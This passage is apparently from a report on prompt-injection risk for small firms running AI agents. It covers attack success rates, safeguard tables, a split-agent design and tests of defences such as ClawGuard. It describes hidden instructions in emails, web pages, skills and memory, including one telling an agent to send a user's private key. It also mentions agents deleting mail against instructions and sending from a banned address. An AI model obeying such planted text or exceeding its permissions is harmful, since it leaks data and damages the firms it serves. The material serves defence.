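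OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. In August 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 percent of the time. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, in which instructions are hidden in emails, web pages and other material, the average success rate was 3.77 percent, or about 75 times as high. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports both figures and slightly lower indirect rates for two related models, Terra (3.32 percent) and Luna (2.94 percent). The two kinds of test used different attacks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. A higher rate for indirect attacks makes sense, though, since an agent has to use the material it fetches and can't distrust all of it.

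OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 3.77 percent can't be meaningfully ranked against Fable 5.1's 0.1 percent, because the companies used different attacks and tasks. Both models now have successors.

### What a 1 percent risk becomes

An attack with a low success rate per attempt can become likely to succeed at least once over many attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent.

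| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts aren't independent, however. If one hidden text in every hundred works every time and the other 99 never work, the average success rate is 1 percent. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times still has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding, while one who sends 100 different texts has about a 63 percent chance. Most real attacks probably fall between these extremes.

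Anthropic's figures show a mild version of this effect. If each attempt on Fable 5 had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would have risen from 0.6 percent after one attempt to 8.6 percent after 15. The measured rate after 15 was 6.5 percent, presumably because some scenarios were easier to attack than others, so extra attempts on the hard ones added little.

An attacker can also learn from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula implies, but a firm that spots a suspicious email can lower the odds by blocking the sender. Once someone finds a text that works reliably on a popular model, sending it to a thousand firms is hardly more work than sending it to one. The firms' risks are then correlated, so that in most months nobody loses anything, but in a bad month many firms with the same model and framework could be robbed together.

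Counting every incoming email as an attempt would also be a mistake, because nearly all of the more than 15,000 founders who contact LAUNCH each year just want money. If one message in 5,000 carried an attack, an agent reading them all would face three attempts a year, and at a 1 percent success rate the annual risk of a successful attack would be about 3 percent. If one in 100 did, the agent would face 150 attempts and the risk would be 78 percent. Both shares are invented, and the true one is unknown. It could rise quickly if criminals found agents worth attacking.

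### Better models or a different design

Some model developers are optimistic. In July 2026 Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The later Fable 5.1 had a rate of successful attacks after 15 attempts almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's. If progress continued at close to this pace, successful attacks on the best models might become so rare that a small firm would have more to fear from its agent's own mistakes.

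Others think the weakness comes from the design. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". On this view, training can make the model confuse the two less often, but it doesn't create that boundary. In the same month, OpenAI warned that the attacks were unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). *Your Agent, Their Asset* calls the weaknesses inherent to the architecture of agents, because attacks on an agent's capabilities still worked 63.8 percent of the time under the strongest of three defences.

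McCauley and colleagues also blame design, specifically OpenClaw's. They write that agents aren't inherently insecure, and that OpenClaw failed because it gave a model wide powers without firm limits. Their employer sells some of the protection they recommend, but LivePI's group-chat result supports their view. All five models failed there because the framework had labelled a stranger as the user. A better model would have received the same misleading label, but the developers could correct it in the software.

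Part of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. The published rates are good evidence that newer models resist known attacks much better, so a firm has a strong reason not to economise on the model that reads its mail. But the rates can't show that the next cleverly written email will fail. A firm deciding whether its agent may both read strangers' mail and send out investor records needs something closer to a guarantee, and so far the sceptics are right that training hasn't provided one. Anthropic itself supplements training with two filters in its programming agent, one for incoming material and one that blocks dangerous actions.

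### From success rates to losses

A firm's expected loss from hidden instructions is roughly the number of attacks its agent reads, multiplied by the share that succeed and the average cost of each success. Laboratories measure only the share that succeed, and their test conditions can make it higher or lower than in a real office. Anthropic notes that attackers in some of its tests can practise on the exact scenario, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks discovery with each try. But many firms run older or cheaper models than the most publicized ones, with connections they put together themselves, which can make attacks more likely to succeed.

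The harm from a successful attack varies even more. An attacker who controls an agent with access to a public events calendar gains almost nothing. The same attack on an agent like the one Calacanis described in February, with access to the whole company's documents and chat, could expose the terms of every investment. LivePI counted cryptocurrency transfers from a test wallet, so it could not measure harm to a real business, such as lost deals or angry founders.

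Nobody has published losses from a group of firms that use agents, and the firms themselves may not know what they have lost. Wang and colleagues detected leaks by planting decoy secrets and checking whether they turned up in the agent's messages or tool calls. A venture firm could do something similar by adding an invented investor to its database, with an email address that appears nowhere else. Any message to that address would show that someone had obtained the record. The message wouldn't show whether the leak came from an agent, an employee or a conventional database break-in, but if a few hundred firms did this for a year, they would produce better evidence about real thefts than any of the rates above.

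## What safeguards small firms use and how well they work

A firm can tell an agent not to do something, or it can set up the software so that the agent can't. Summer Yue's instruction to wait and SaaStr's ban on an email address were only text for the model to consider. A login without permission to delete mail would have prevented deletions from Yue's inbox, whatever the model produced.

OpenClaw's developers call written rules "soft guidance only". For enforcement, they rely on limits to the tools an agent can use, approval gates, sandboxes (isolated environments for running the agent's tools) and lists of permitted contacts. Operators can switch these safeguards off, and some are off from the start. By default, an OpenClaw agent runs commands on its computer without asking anyone for approval. The developers say this is deliberate and meant for a single trusted owner.

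Written rules have some effect. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted a harmless habit in an OpenClaw agent's memory, that of adding a short review of risks to its documents. The agent did so in 14 of 30 tasks. The number fell to four when the memory also held a policy against unrequested additions, and to zero when the user's own request overrode the habit. Even with no failures in 30 tasks, the true failure rate could be almost one in ten.

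An enforced limit only works if the agent can't change it. OpenClaw stops an agent from loosening its own rules on running commands, and lets it edit only a few other settings.

### Ten common measures

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Access to the owner's whole mailbox and saved logins | Misuse of whatever people share with the agent | Someone has to forward mail and share calendars |
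| Read-only access | Deleting, editing or sending through that account | Copying private data out by another route | A person makes the final change |
| Separate machine or sandbox | Damage to files and programs elsewhere | Damage inside online accounts | More set-up, and some tools stop working |
| Lists of allowed recipients and tools | Messages to strangers and use of unnecessary tools | Harmful use of the permitted ones | Someone has to add each new contact |
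| Approval gates | Actions that a person recognises as wrong | Bad requests that a person approves | Work waits for an answer |
| Spending caps | Runaway bills | Waste below the cap | Jobs can stop halfway |
| Vetted skills | Malicious code that a reviewer can recognise | Well-hidden code and later updates | Time, and a smaller choice of skills |
| Activity logs | Nothing directly, but they help people find silent failures | Any harm done before somebody looks | Reading time |
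| Backups | Permanent loss of data | Leaks and messages already sent | Occasional tests that they work |
| Supervised first runs | Frequent errors in ordinary cases | Rare errors and attacks | A slow start |

Operators often buy a separate machine first, but this doesn't protect online accounts the agent can use. Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, and the damage happened in her online mailbox. A sandbox has the same gap, since an agent inside one can still send email if it has the login. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the feature as optional and "not a perfect security boundary".

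Lists of permitted contacts can restrict both who can message an agent and whom it can message. OpenClaw normally answers a stranger's private message with a short code and ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. A list of permitted recipients would have prevented AgFunder's newsroom agents from contacting about a hundred people. A fixed list is harder to use with a booking agent, because most of the people it writes to are new contacts.

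A spending cap has to be set in the model company's account settings or in the framework, because an instruction to be economical is only another written rule. With a cap of €100 a day, Artem Daniliants would have spent at most €700 in his week with OpenClaw instead of about €2,000. A cap may stop a job with half the invitations sent, so the operator needs an alert when the agent reaches it.

A skill's popularity is weak evidence that it is safe. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration in which a malicious skill gained more than 4,000 downloads within an hour by exploiting weaknesses in the download system. A small firm can reduce the risk by installing very few skills and reading their instructions, but it may need a programmer to check the code.

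Logs and backups help only if the agent can't alter them. A backup saved Jason Lemkin's database, but if the Replit agent's login had also given it access to the backup, a wrong command might have deleted both. Logs can also leak private data. OpenClaw keeps full transcripts of its sessions on disk, where any program with access to the files can read them.

Operators need to supervise far more runs than the three deals SaaStr supervised. To be 95 percent confident that an agent makes mistakes in fewer than one job in ten, an operator would need 29 correct runs in a row, because an agent that fails one job in ten has just under a 5 percent chance (0.9²⁹) of getting that many right. To show a rate below one in a hundred, the operator would need about 300. Even then, the result would apply only to jobs similar to those tested, and Yue's small test inbox was not similar enough to the real one.

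### Whether people read what they approve

An approval gate requires a person to approve an agent's action, but that person may click without reading. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 percent of permission requests, and warned that frequent requests lead people to stop paying close attention. The figure doesn't show how many requests people read, because most were probably harmless and would have been approved anyway. But when approval is nearly always the right choice, people have little reason to read the next request carefully.

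An approval step can fail even when there is only one request to review. 10K asked for approval before sending SaaStr's brunch invitation, but still sent it from the banned address. The approval step would have worked better if the request had shown the sending address along with the text and the number of recipients.

A firm can keep people attentive by asking for their approval less often. The pitch-reading agent described earlier made 48 tool requests to process twelve pitches. At ten seconds each, approving them all would take eight minutes every morning, and nearly all would be requests to open a page or add a row. Requiring approval only for outgoing mail and deletions would leave the partner with a few decisions that matter. Unanswered requests should expire as refusals, or the safeguard will fail whenever the partner can't respond.

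### A booking agent in separate parts

LAUNCH's booking agent searched the web, read the guest database and sent invitations, so it had all three elements of the "lethal trifecta": exposure to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. Two agents could do most of the same work if one searched the web, the other read the database, and a producer sent the invitations.

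The first agent, a scout, searches news sites and podcasts each morning. It has no login for the guest database or email. For each guest it suggests, it fills in a short form with the person's name, company, topic and a link. A program with no language model in it then checks the name against the database and finds an email address. If the database doesn't respond, the program stops and shows an error, whereas the agent at LAUNCH carried on without telling Oliver Corzan.

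The second agent receives the form, that one guest's record, the free dates and a template, and drafts an invitation. It can't open web pages or send anything. The producer sees the recipient, the sending address, the subject and the whole message. When he clicks, a mail program sends exactly that text.

| Part | Private data | Outsiders' text | Way to send information out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Whole guest database | Yes | Yes |
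| Scout | None | Yes | Yes, through the web addresses it requests |
| Drafter | One guest's record and the free dates | Only the short form | No |
| Send button | Only what is in the approved message | Only what is in the approved message | Yes, after a person clicks |

The scout has no access to the database, and the drafter can read private data but can't send it out. A hostile web page could still cause the scout to put an instruction in the form's "topic" field, though length limits and a fixed list of topics would make this harder. The page could also cause the scout to recommend an impostor, and the producer would have to notice the error.

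Guests' replies need similar treatment because they are also text from strangers. A third agent without tools could sort them into "yes", "no", "another date" and "ask a person". OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* recommends this kind of reader agent for untrusted mail. It also describes a default setting that lets agents message one another, which could undo the separation unless the operator restricts which pairs can communicate. The agents also need separate memory files, or an instruction planted in the scout's notes could reach the drafter.

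Approving each invitation would add little work for the producer. Jason Calacanis expected to send about 450 invitations for 50 episodes, or nine per episode, which would take nine minutes to approve at a minute each. The drawback is that the drafter couldn't look up a guest's latest interview to write a better opening line.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that CaMeL, which uses a similar separation to keep untrusted text from changing the agent's plan, solved 77 percent of tasks on a standard test, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

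Ma and colleagues built a version for OpenClaw in which no process both reads outside material and acts on the outside world. Claims from emails and web pages go into a low-trust part of the memory, and a separate process must check them before they can guide any action. Attacks that planted false rules in memory succeeded in 372 of 480 trials on ordinary OpenClaw and in 6 of 480 with the new design. The agent still completed its task in 458 trials. The researchers tested their own design, so another group's attacks might succeed more often.

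### ClawGuard and tests of other defences

ClawGuard is a program that checks each of an agent's actions against a list of rules for the job (Zhao, Li and colleagues, *ClawGuard*, 2026). Before the agent opens anything, the model turns the user's request into lists of the websites, files and commands it will need, and the user confirms them. The software then compares every tool request with those lists and with some permanent bans. It blocks forbidden requests and asks a person about any that the lists don't cover.

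In an example of how ClawGuard works, a user asks an agent to summarize three blog posts. The third post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to a stranger. The agent tries to run a command that would do this, but ClawGuard blocks it because the task doesn't require commands and the key is in a forbidden folder. The agent then saves the summary as planned.

The researchers tested ClawGuard on OpenClaw with five models and 1,734 attack scenarios from six existing collections. They used GPT-5.4 to judge from the record of each run whether the attack had succeeded. The table gives the success rates for the two collections whose attacks succeeded most often against unprotected agents.

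| Model | Attacks in skills: without | With ClawGuard | Attacks in tool descriptions: without | With ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7% | 13.1% | 66.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 40.5% | 11.9% | 38.1% | 10.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.3% | 10.7% | 39.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.8% | 6.0% | 35.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

Hidden instructions in web pages and documents rarely worked even without ClawGuard. Their highest success rate was 6.2 percent, and ClawGuard reduced every rate to below 1 percent. Most of the protection against these attacks came from the choice of model. In the table, too, Sonnet 4.6 without ClawGuard did better than any other model with it.

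ClawGuard also prevented some legitimate work. When the researchers refused every request for approval, agents completed 87.4 percent as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. With up to three approvals per task, the figure rose to 95.1 percent. Completion fell most on web tasks, the closest to guest research, to 78.5 percent without approvals and 91.7 percent with them. Token use rose by about 5 percent, which would add roughly $15 on a day when LAUNCH spends $300.

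The best figures for security and for usefulness come from different conditions. In the attack tests, the software refused every request that would have gone to a person. The 95.1 percent result came from tasks without attacks, in which a person approved up to three requests. The tests therefore don't show how often a tired user would approve an attacker's request. Zhao, Li and colleagues acknowledge they didn't measure the burden of approvals over long use.

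Some of the attacks that still worked changed the agent's judgment rather than its actions. One planted instruction caused a skill that reviews websites to give environmentally friendly ones a high score without examining them. A similar instruction in a venture firm's pitch-screening skill could favour one founder. Restricting which files the agent can use would not prevent this, because the agent is supposed to give scores.

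*AutoDojo* (2026) independently tested ten other defences. It used a language model to rewrite each attack repeatedly, with only the success or failure of the last attempt as feedback. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, blocked all the standard attacks when it protected GPT-4o mini, but 28 percent succeeded after rewriting. Defences that restrict the whole system generally held up better than filters.

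*MetaPI* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test in November. It tested defences against 183 attacks that adapt to them and found no defence that was both strongly secure and highly useful. Attacks that altered a step of the agent's task succeeded more often than attacks that added a new one. For example, an attack on a booking agent could change the address on an invitation the producer was expecting to approve.

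Ma and colleagues tested ClawGuard and three other defences against their memory attacks. Each worked in some scenarios, but in others it let many attacks through or stopped the agent from doing its job. The researchers were comparing these defences with their own, and had to adapt them to a task they weren't designed for.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed

OpenClaw 2.0 added many of the controls that early users lacked. Each session can now have read-only, guarded, workspace or full access, and only administrators can grant full access. However, according to the release notes, *v2026.8.1*, sessions that began before the upgrade keep their old permissions until someone changes them, so upgrading alone doesn't secure an old agent.

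OpenClaw now limits each approval to an exact command and, for a script, to the exact contents that the person reviewed. If the script changes, it needs a new approval. However, an unchanged script may still call other software that has changed since the review. An operator can also approve a recurring job once and revoke the permission later, which should reduce clicks.

With a new password store, OpenClaw can let the agent use a login by inserting the password into a request to an approved website without passing it to the model. A hidden instruction therefore can't make the model reveal that password, although it could still make the model misuse the account. The store isn't encrypted on disk, and the protection covers only certain kinds of connection.

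OpenClaw's audit records now show more about who approved an action and why the software allowed or refused it. The new message history records details about each message but not its text, so it could help a firm establish that an email was sent but not what it said. OpenClaw also labels text from web searches and other network tools as untrusted, but its developers acknowledge that such text can still influence the model.

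TechSpot reports that sandboxing has improved but remains off by default. Franzen concludes that OpenClaw can increasingly address concerns about isolation, but "not necessarily by default". Firms without technical staff are the least likely to find and change these settings.

Nobody appears to have published an independent security test of OpenClaw 2.0. The security company AISLE audited earlier versions and reported 15 faults, which the developers fixed. But the OpenClaw team counts about half of all the changes it has ever accepted as part of the new release, so the earlier audits are weak evidence about the security of much of its code.

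### Other products on the same points

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox that is on from the start. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls*, the sandbox restricts where the agent can save files and asks the operator before connecting to an unlisted address. This would stop a theft that sends data to a new website, but not one that uses the firm's own Gmail account, because the operator has to permit Gmail for the agent to do its job. NemoClaw leaves detection of prompt injection to OpenClaw, according to NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope*.

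Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a sandbox for the commands it runs, but Anthropic advises against relying on the sandbox alone for unattended work because it doesn't cover the agent's other tools. Anthropic suggests adding a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). Google's programming agent, Gemini CLI, has a planning mode in which the model can only read until the user approves its plan. Its default mode prompts the user about each action, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026).

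Managed services such as Anthropic's routines remove the risk that an owner will leave a control page open to the internet. A connected mailbox is still exposed, because the agent has the same login wherever it runs. A firm choosing between products should therefore check whether it can let the agent read mail without also letting it send or delete mail.

### Advice for firms without security staff

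Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. It advised them to use safeguards outside the model to limit the harm from a successful attack. *ASTELD* reports that Microsoft recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated virtual machine, with low-privilege logins and without access to anyone's main work or personal accounts.

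OpenClaw includes a command, "openclaw security audit", that checks an installation for common mistakes. Its developers suggest running it after every change to the settings and fixing the problems it finds in a set order, starting with any agent that has powerful tools and accepts messages from strangers, then any control page that people can reach from the internet. A small firm can do this in an afternoon. However, the command can't determine whether the firm's booking agent needs access to the investor database, and SiliconANGLE notes that users of version 2.0 still have to secure their own installations.

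### Who is responsible for an agent's mistakes

A firm can't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a chatbot's advice, not an agent's action. But a firm whose agent emails a customer the wrong price would have trouble making the same argument.

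Firms have additional duties when personal data leaks. In Britain, the firm that decides how to use the data remains responsible for it even when using a supplier's software. The firm must normally tell the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A founder's confidential sales figures may not count as personal data. If they don't, the firm's obligations depend mainly on what it promised the founder and on the law of confidentiality.

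Whether the firm can recover its losses from a supplier is much less settled and depends on the contract and the country. OpenClaw's developers normally close a report of prompt injection without action unless the attack also got past an enforced limit, such as a sandbox or an approval gate. If an agent had permission to send the investor list and did so because of instructions in a stranger's email, the developers would consider that the software had worked as designed.
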